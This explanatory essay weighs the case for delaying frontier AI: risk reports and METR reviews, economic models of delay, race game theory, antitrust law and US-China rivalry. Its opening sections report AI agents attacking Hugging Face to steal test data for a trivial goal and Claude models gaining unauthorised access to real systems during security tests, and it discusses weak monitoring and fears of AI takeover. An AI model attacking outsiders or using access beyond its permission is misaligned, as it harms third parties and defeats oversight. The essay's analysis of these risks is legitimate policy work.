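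Sceptics can fairly reply that nobody was hurt and that one company's defences ended the attack. OpenAI had also weakened the safeguards and set tasks that may have been impossible. Stealing test data is far from disabling a country's power supply, and the incident is not direct evidence of how soon AI systems might be able to do that.

It is evidence, however, that agents will attack outsiders to achieve a trivial goal. If more capable agents did the same, only their skill and their targets' defences would limit the damage. Amodei fears that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, though this is one person's forecast.

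Other developers have had similar but less serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had connected them to the internet by mistake. Claude therefore had some reason to think its targets were not real, which makes the failing milder. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A later search of 481 million found no others as serious.

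These incidents make catastrophic harm from more capable agents plausible, but experts still disagree widely about how likely it is.

### Is safety work falling behind?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. The company argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities or severe undetected misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from any misalignment that did exist.

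In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

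This finding is the clearest support for the claim that safety work is lagging, because limited capability is the only protection that developers are working to remove, by making models more capable. As models improve, alignment and safeguards will have to provide that protection instead, and METR's reviewers did not think Anthropic had shown that they could.

Anthropic had also become less confident. A security writer's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" since its previous report and had disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse. Its best tests of automated research had become too easy to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that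 catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

An opponent of delay can point out that Anthropic and METR both rated the risk low. There is also no common scale for measuring how many months safety is behind capability. Stronger models may speed up safety research by doing some of it and by giving researchers more realistic systems to study.

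Whether safety work speeds up enough depends partly on how much effort companies put into it. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind its rivals would do it too much harm. Benton was about to join METR and so is not a neutral observer, but the argument does not depend on anyone at these companies acting in bad faith. On the present evidence, developers' ability to show that a model is safe has clearly fallen behind model capabilities. It is harder to say whether safety itself has, since nobody can measure it well.

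### Would developers use the time well?

Amodei, who in 2023 saw no use for extra time, now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" for alignment research. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives a more general reason why the date of a pause matters. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with human-level ability at most intellectual tasks. Researchers can study only weaker systems until they have AGI itself to probe, restrain and use as an assistant.

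Bostrom assumes that safety progress will be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about a year, moderate for several years and then very slow. On that assumed schedule, a short pause late in development is worth more than an equally long one earlier, or in Bostrom's words, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The schedule also requires developers to keep control of the system while they study it, which OpenAI failed to do with a weaker system in July.

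A badly designed delay could make matters worse when it ended. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that developers would keep improving their algorithms and data under a cap on training compute. If they expected the cap to lapse, they could also prepare for a burst of development afterwards. This build-up of unused computing power and better methods is known as an overhang. Bostrom warns that it could lead to an explosive advance when the pause ended, giving society no chance to adapt to the weaker models in between.

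Suppose the largest training run a company can afford triples every year. After a two-year freeze, the company could immediately run one nine times the size of the old limit, and better algorithms would add to the jump. Finke proposes raising the limit in stages instead. If the limit tripled every six months, it would take another two years to catch up with what the company could afford. Evaluators could examine the new models at each of the four steps, but the restriction would have lasted four years instead of two.

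Finke recommends a delay of fixed length, after which an organisation set up at the start would specify when development could safely go further. That gives researchers a deadline and the parties time to agree on what counts as safe. But a delay that limits only the size of training runs, without a programme of safety research, could leave the world no safer.

### What delay would cost

About 170,000 people die every day from all causes, or some 62 million a year. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a year's delay could mean that millions of people die of diseases that AI would otherwise have cured in time.

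Delay would probably do less harm than that comparison implies. New treatments need clinical trials and then years to reach patients, as Bostrom acknowledges, so a model that arrives a year later doesn't necessarily delay every cure by a year. Most of the proposed restrictions would also let companies keep using existing models for medical research. Still, some people would die who would otherwise have lived, and nobody could identify them.

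The economic cost could be large too. If AI would raise annual growth from 2% to 10%, a one-year delay would leave income about 7% lower at every later date (1.02 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.93). A pause might also cause a recession, because companies have invested so much in AI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute that such changes would come suddenly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Inventors may improve a technology quickly, but companies still have to build useful products from it, and people and institutions have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and production lines around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to adapt to AI similarly. They think limiting who may have the technology would concentrate power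 in a few companies, so they prefer resilience, such as better computer security.

If hospitals and factories take decades to make good use of AI, delaying frontier development by a year postpones few of the benefits. People often cite slow adoption as a reason not to pause, but it also weakens the objection that a pause would delay those benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger objection is that restrictions could do harm while addressing a danger they consider exaggerated.

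The Hugging Face incident supports both sides of this dispute. The agents did damage both inside a developer's test environment and from it, before any customer had adopted the model, so slow adoption offered no protection. But Hugging Face's own defences stopped the agents, which is how resilience should work.

Adaptation also requires regulators to notice harm while they can still correct it. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes the difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time they understand the harms, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. Regulators writing detailed alignment rules in 2023 would have had little idea what agents would do in 2026. But if regulators wait for conclusive evidence of harm, companies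 and customers may by then depend on the systems.

Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to reverse. This counts in favour of short, renewable waiting periods, and against both publishing the weights of a dangerous model and imposing a ban that becomes permanent by default.

### A simple calculation

Suppose a catastrophe would destroy *N* years' worth of AI's benefits, and a delay of *T* years would cut the probability of catastrophe by *d*. The delay loses *T* years of benefits and saves *d* × *N* years on average, so it is worthwhile when *d* × *N* > *T*. The table shows the reduction in risk needed to break even.

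| Length of delay | *N* = 50 years | *N* = 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | 0.33 percentage points | 0.017 percentage points |
| One year | 2 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
| Five years | 10 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |

Someone who thinks mainly of people alive today might set *N* near 50, while someone who includes later generations might set it at 1,000 or far more. At 1,000, even a very small reduction in risk justifies a year's delay. People who agree on all the facts about AI can therefore disagree about a pause if they give different weight to later generations.

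The calculation uses the average effect of a delay, which can be misleading. Suppose the first year of a pause cuts the risk by three percentage points and the second by one. With *N* at 50, the two years save 0.04 × 50 = 2 years of benefits, which only offsets the two years lost by waiting. But the first year saves 1.5 years of benefits and the second saves only half a year. Since each year of delay loses one year of benefits, the best choice is to stop after the first.

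The calculation also assumes that delay reduces risk, but delay could increase it, which would make *d* negative. Bostrom lists several ways this might happen: a pause could move development to less scrupulous companies or into secret military programmes, and a premature one could discredit later warnings. A catastrophe that killed everyone would destroy far more than AI's benefits, so counting only those benefits understates the loss. Other dangers would continue during the delay, and some people would die before it ended. Economists have built models that include several of these complications.

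### What the formal models add

A pause could carry risk even while it lasted. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) considers the case where dangerous technology already exists, so a society that stops advancing still faces some risk every year. Growth can then reduce the total risk. For example, if a society faces a 0.5% annual risk until it develops a protective technology, the total risk is about 9.5% if development takes 20 years but 4.9% if it takes 10.

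Growth also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety. Risk may therefore first rise with wealth and then fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In the original version of the paper, Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity might be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may be high.

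The conclusion depends on a society using its wealth to become safer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that poor coordination could prevent this, and that people might learn of the danger only after an AI system's values had become fixed. The conclusion also depends on the type of risk. Faster growth shortens the time spent exposed to a danger that recurs every year, but a one-off danger, such as launching a misaligned superintelligence, calls for better preparation. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that if transformative AI is close, a few years spent developing protective technologies first could be quite valuable. The growth models therefore provide a much stronger case against general stagnation than against a limited delay to frontier AI.

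The economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should run AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. Society can stop at any time and keep the consumption it has reached. It should stop when a year of life becomes worth 10 times a year's consumption, where 10 is the growth rate *g* divided by the annual risk *δ*. Jones assumes that a year of life is initially worth about 6 times a year's consumption.

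How fast the ratio rises depends on how much people value becoming richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the society should run AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow about 55-fold, and the chance of extinction would be about one in three. If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that well-being approaches a ceiling, the society should stop after about four and a half years. Consumption would then be up 57%, and the chance of extinction would be 4%. This difference in preferences, which economists cannot easily measure, changes the acceptable risk eightfold. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI lengthens their lives as well as making them richer. However, the model assumes that waiting doesn't make AI safer, so its results do not directly show the value of a pause.

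*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models industries choosing when to adopt a technology that speeds up productivity growth but may turn out to cause a disaster. Society learns about the danger over time, so the best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as the danger is better understood. When the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly. Unregulated companies adopt too fast because they do not pay for all the damage. A uniform tax generally corrects only part of this problem, because some industries pose greater risks than others. The model gives more direct support for caution in using AI than for a halt to training. If people learn about the dangers mainly by using AI, slow adoption would also slow the learning.

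Bostrom's models favour much shorter delays than most supporters of restraint want. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because everyone now alive will die without it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by ending ageing. If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

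A launch can also wait while researchers make it safer. The best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the initial risk, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are annual death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch immediately. These are some of the waiting times given in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

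| Annual reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The annual reductions are proportional, so a 10% reduction lowers a 20% risk to 18% in the first year. The longest delays come at intermediate rates of progress, because very slow progress usually makes waiting pointless and very fast progress soon lowers the risk enough that no further waiting is needed.

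These waits are short because people die during them. About 2.5% of those alive die each year, and each loses a possible 1,400 years of life, so a year's delay reduces expected life by an average of 0.025 × 1,400 = 35 years per person. To make up for that, the year has to cut the risk by roughly 2.5 percentage points, or somewhat less if the risk is already high. The simple calculation with *N* at 1,000 required only a tenth of a point, because it treated a year's delay as one lost year of benefits and left out the people who would die before the benefits arrived.

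The best length of delay also depends on other assumptions. With a 20% initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months, after which the risk is still almost 19%. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the best delay grows to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, it is best to launch immediately. Adding ordinary risk aversion raises the best delay to 1.1 years.

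Bostrom also models safety tests that a system is more likely to fail the more dangerous it is. Basing the launch date on the test results is then better than fixing it in advance, but this only works if the people in charge act on them. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff received a warning and let the evaluation continue.

The most controversial assumption in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that only people alive today count. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader objected that the calculation sets aside nearly all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would quote it as a vague argument for acceleration. Bostrom replied that concern for existing people may be part of a more plausible moral view, and so is worth analysing separately. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström counts the paper as a case for acceleration, a position he calls abhorrent in present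 circumstances. The paper recommends no policy, and Bostrom acknowledges that very long delays can be justified if future generations count and the delay lowers the risk of extinction.

Even so, considering the interests of humanity as a whole doesn't always lead to a very low tolerance for risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the danger of launching AGI against the other dangers that accumulate while humanity waits, and was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. Binder also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk. In Bostrom's models, people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, while people who are young, healthy and comfortable lose less by waiting for a safer one.

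## Whether restraint only helps rivals

Several companies and at least two countries are competing to build advanced AI, and each can hold back only its own work. Opponents of restraint argue that if one developer slows down and the others do not, the world will get the same technology almost as soon, from people who took less care. In most models of delay, this competition is absent, and humanity is a single decision-maker that can choose when to launch advanced AI.

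Companies and countries both argue that restraint only helps their rivals. A government can address this concern among companies by passing a law that binds every company on its territory at once. No authority can impose such a law on both the United States and China, so they would have to rely on a treaty, on trust, or on making it harder for the other to catch up.

### Two versions of the race

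Axios describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard case in game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on what others do. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose to pause or race. Each cell shows A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. A promise to pause doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking it.

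Now suppose that AI built in a hurry is likely to harm the winner too, so that winning alone is worth only 2.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B races, A should still race. But if B pauses, A does better by pausing too, and neither side has a reason to cheat. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each side needs only assurance that the other will pause.

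How confident A must be that B will pause depends on the value of winning alone. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so pausing is better when *p* is above one half. If winning alone were worth 2.5 instead of 2, *p* would have to be above two-thirds. If it were worth 3 or more, no amount of trust would make pausing the better choice.

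Much of the dispute is over which of the two tables is correct. President Trump, who calls the fears about AI a hoax, has no reason to discount the value of winning. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September, as Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, compares the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and says that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. On that view, winning an unsafe race alone is worth little. John Strand, who owns a security company, told the technology news site TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes "the other guy is going to slow down too". That is true in the second table, but in the first a developer would race even if it believed its rival would slow down.

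Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop whatever its rivals do, in effect disputes a different payoff, the one for both developers racing. If racing would probably destroy both, that payoff might be −1 instead of 1. With the second table's other payoffs unchanged, a developer would then do better to pause even if its rival were certain to race.

A pause can also hold under the first table if the two sides face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose that each round has a chance *q* of being followed by another, and that once either side races, the other never pauses again. Pausing every time is worth 3/(1 − *q*) on average, while racing is worth 4 at once and then 1 a round, or 4 + *q*/(1 − *q*). Pausing is worth more when *q* is above one-third. This favors many short pauses over one long one, since a side that cheats gains less before the other responds. The case for pausing fails if the sides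 cannot see what the other is doing, or if a single round of racing decides the contest. People who expect recursive self-improvement to give its first owner an unbeatable lead think one round might be decisive.

### Rivalry between companies

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone. Events in June support their explanation. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Google released a new model on 3 June, Anthropic called for a global pause mechanism on 4 June, and Anthropic released two of its most advanced models on 9 June.

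Still, companies sometimes stop without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI paused training after the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic put off its next pretraining run. Both evidently thought a delay of some weeks was acceptable. A delay of a year is very different, because a company could lose its place at the frontier.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia deny that there is a dilemma. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports Zuckerberg's view that "significant liability" already gives every laboratory a reason to train its models safely. Huang says each company should pace itself until it is confident of releasing something the market will appreciate, and that "we don't need any new laws". If they are right, a careless company loses money whatever its competitors do, and no agreement is necessary.

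This is plausible for ordinary faults. A company whose model leaks customers' data will lose business and may have to pay damages. It is much less plausible for catastrophes. Amodei fears a takeover of the internet, which could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company can't pay more than it owns, so once the damage is enough to bankrupt it, a larger disaster costs its shareholders nothing extra. Companies also become liable only after the harm is done. Huang has a commercial interest too, since Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies in the race.

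### Could companies lawfully agree to slow down?

The companies could try to solve this by agreeing on a slower pace, but such an agreement may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Like an agreement to raise prices, an agreement to improve products more slowly can leave customers with less for their money.

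A good motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument and said, in effect, that they should take it to Congress.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's AI company, which the suit calls SpaceXAI. They filed in a federal court in California and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the companies made an illegal agreement on pacing, largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and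 Hassabis publicly endorsed the essay. The plaintiffs argue that a slower pace makes a subscription less valuable.

The plaintiffs do not dismiss the danger. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the most powerful technology companies control its safety. The plaintiffs object to the companies making safety agreements among themselves, but not to their asking Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

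The subscribers' hardest task may be proving an agreement. Competitors can lawfully slow down for the same reason if each decides separately. Musk endorsed the proposal with "Dario is right", and Hassabis said that the details needed working through. Neither remark included a speed, a date or a limit on training. But a court can infer an agreement from circumstances, and a public proposal that three rivals accept within a day at least suggests one. The subscribers would also have to show a loss, even though the models they pay for have kept improving. The case appears to be at an early stage, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

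Amodei had foreseen the problem. His essay asked the US government to mediate between the companies "or at least enable" their discussions, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need an exemption or legislation to start work.

Both can be right, because the legal risk depends on what the companies do together. Each company can admit outside evaluators on its own, and courts are unlikely to object if companies share a method for detecting misaligned agents. Musk's suggestion that competitors review each other's new models for a week or two before release is riskier, because it would reveal unreleased products to rivals. A joint promise not to train above a certain level is close to what antitrust law is meant to prevent. Altman's approach therefore covers safety work but probably not limits on the pace of development.

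Congress could pass an exemption, but it has shown little interest in doing so. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one for "the most powerful companies in the history of the world". He fears they would collude and stifle competition. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views on AI safety cooperation in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts also opposed a formal exemption, but welcomed guidance from regulators.

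In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a joint statement that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. A similar statement on AI could clarify which conversations between companies the agencies consider lawful. It would not bind the courts or stop customers from suing, so it would probably encourage companies to share test results without making them willing to agree on limits to how fast they develop AI.

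Rivalry between American companies is a weaker objection to legislation than to voluntary restraint, mainly because a law could bind them all. If Congress imposed the same waiting period on every frontier company, none would need to coordinate with the others, and none would fall behind them by obeying.

The Trump administration has so far preferred a pledge. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI in general). The one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding", calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed but called it only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's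 AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord may spread some good practices, but it leaves each company to police itself, so it does little to change the incentive to race.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

An American law restricting AI companies would not bind Chinese ones. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) reports that Republicans including House Speaker Mike Johnson fear regulation could let China win the race. Trump told reporters on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that people who wanted brakes were trying to stop the country's progress because it was "leading China by a lot". He also ruled out combining the two countries' AI efforts, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

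A large lead, however, is a reason to think the United States could slow down without falling behind. Trump's argument is stronger if the lead is small or uncertain, and the evidence on its size is mixed. Castillo and Chan write that Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable.

Amodei agrees with much of the administration's argument. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as writing that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He expects Chinese projects to run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. He thinks that even if nothing went wrong, China could use AI-driven drones and other weapons to dominate democracies.

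In the second table, this means that losing the race is much worse than 0. If it is worth −5, pausing is better only when each side is more than 6/7, or about 86%, sure that the other will pause too. Someone can therefore believe that an unsafe race is bad even for the winner and still refuse to pause without very good evidence that the other side will do the same. Later sections discuss how governments could get that evidence.

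Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he questions what leading means, since one country could have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories. A small advantage on benchmarks also does not produce drones, which require minerals, factories and trained engineers as well. He sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, in which Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but then assumes that a Chinese government would control it well enough to win wars. Both fears could be justified, since a system might obey for years before it failed. But a system cannot be both out of control and reliably obedient at the same time, so people who argue for racing have to say which is more likely.

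### How China responded

Chinese officials reacted to the September essay with hostility. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The Commerce Ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Some reports attributed the phrase "Cold War playbook" to the government, but it came from an editorial in the state-run newspaper *Global Times*.

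The main complaint was about chips. Amodei had asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of foreign data centres. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the *Global Times* that Amodei admitted pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

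Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already been sceptical of Anthropic's June call for a pause mechanism. They argued that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities, that companies can train models secretly in private data centres, and that several generations of models would appear while diplomats negotiated. They also said too many start-ups, universities and open-source groups work on AI for any pause to cover them all. This last point is a weak objection to a limit on frontier training, because few organisations can afford such training, though it would matter more if distributed training became practical.

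Their political argument is harder to answer. Fudan University cites press reports that Anthropic sent engineers to help the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, design offensive cyber operations. Eight other American technology companies had agreed in May to put their AI on the military's classified networks. A Chinese official deciding whether to trust an American pause would have to consider that work might be continuing there. American officials have the same worry about China, and in the assurance game mutual suspicion is enough to keep both sides racing.

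Both governments have agreed to some cooperation. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, they agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Amodei welcomed the plan for a hotline on which the two countries would report AI incidents. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called on both countries to address security risks and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A hotline doesn't restrict anyone's research, so even a government that believes the first table can accept it. It could also give each side some of the evidence it would need to believe the second table.

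### Whether chip controls leave room to slow down

Amodei responds to the race objection by arguing that democracies can slow down by as much as their lead, and that export controls lengthen that lead. If Chinese developers were eight months behind, American developers could stop for eight months before China caught up. If tighter controls halved the speed of Chinese progress, they could stop for 16 months.

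The United States has a large advantage in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. That estimate compares two sites, not the countries' total capacity. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, but sources define a data centre differently, and the number of data centres is a poor measure of computing power.

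Chinese companies have also been able to use Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources in *The Business Times*, the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. This lends some support to the 16-month calculation, although it concerns one company and a complete loss of access.

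The gap in computing power does not translate directly into months of lead, because better algorithms and distillation can both make up for fewer chips. In September, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Claude and GPT. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. If Chinese developers do depend heavily on American models, slower American releases would slow them too, and the United States would lose less ground through restraint than the size of its lead suggests.

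Chip controls also make an agreement harder to reach. They give China a reason to build its own chip industry and to suspect that any call for restraint is an attempt to keep it behind. Bauschard points to a more dangerous possibility, raised in a 2025 report by FP Analytics, that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were about to reach AGI might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became permanent. Amodei wants coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". The controls can give American developers time even if China never agrees to slow down. But once that lead is used up, any further slowdown would depend on Chinese cooperation, which the controls will have made less likely.

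## Who should decide: companies, governments, experts or the public

Every plan for slowing AI needs someone to decide when to slow down and when to speed up again. Who that should be depends partly on competence and partly on legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind people who disagree with them. For example, a patient decides whether to have an operation, even though the surgeon knows better whether it is likely to succeed.

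A decision-maker might have to pass four tests. It should know enough about the systems to judge them. It should have no conflicts of interest, so that it gains nothing by exaggerating or overlooking a danger. It should be accountable, so that someone can question or reverse its decisions, or remove it. And the people affected should have consented, directly or through representatives. These tests are hard to pass together, because most of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that sell them.

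### Company leaders

Company leaders know the most about new models because they see them months before outsiders do. They can also stop a training run within hours, while a legislature may take years to pass a law. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI quarantined the model responsible and delayed its frontier training runs without waiting for an order.

Amodei also argues that a careful company makes the others more careful, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". Rivals can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and they have to match its practices to recruit the same people. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. The effect is strongest when the careful company leads the field, which gives Anthropic a reason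 to stay ahead. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up everyone else.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, thinks companies can slow down without an outside authority. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026), a hostile editorial, quotes him telling them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". In his view, they already face enormous liability for a damaging cyberattack, and customers prefer models that behave predictably. Like Zuckerberg's argument about liability, Sacks's argument is more convincing for costly faults than for catastrophes.

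Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is sincere but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf's main complaint is that Amodei trusts the AI industry to regulate itself. Karpf adds that every part of the pacing plan benefits Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revise any part that gets in its way.

Anthropic had already revised an important promise. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause training if its models' capabilities got ahead of its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping while competitors carried on would not help anyone. This is the usual argument about competition, and it may be right. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and the promise was always going to be hardest to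 keep when it was most needed. The waiting periods Anthropic adopted in November depend on the same management keeping its promises.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cite the February decision. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories range from safety researchers to people who want faster development. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the Future of Life Institute's president, Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

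People with such different views could agree with the sentence for opposite reasons, some because they find Anthropic reckless and others because they find its warnings insincere. The sentence also leaves open whether any other frontier company is safer. METR reached a narrower and better-supported finding, that Anthropic's models were low-risk mainly because their capabilities were limited.

Amodei defended the strategy in his second essay, twelve days after the statement. He concedes that Anthropic has "made many mistakes" but thinks its record supports the approach, and says it has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Even if that is true, it is evidence of good character and does not give anyone outside the company a way to overrule Amodei if he is wrong. Customers who agree to a subscription contract also do not consent to the risk on behalf of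 their neighbours.

Legislation would solve that problem only if the companies did not control its contents. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or a rule comes to serve the firms it should restrain. Karpf accuses Amodei of seeking a version of this, writing that Amodei wants the government to require testing that Anthropic already does, which would burden its rivals more.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points to a different warning sign in OpenAI's proposed regulatory framework. OpenAI described preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws, in far more detail than the thresholds, measurement methods or institutions for assessing models. The order in which these take effect matters, because preemption could remove state protections immediately, while a requirement to have models assessed restrains nobody until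 there are assessors and standards.

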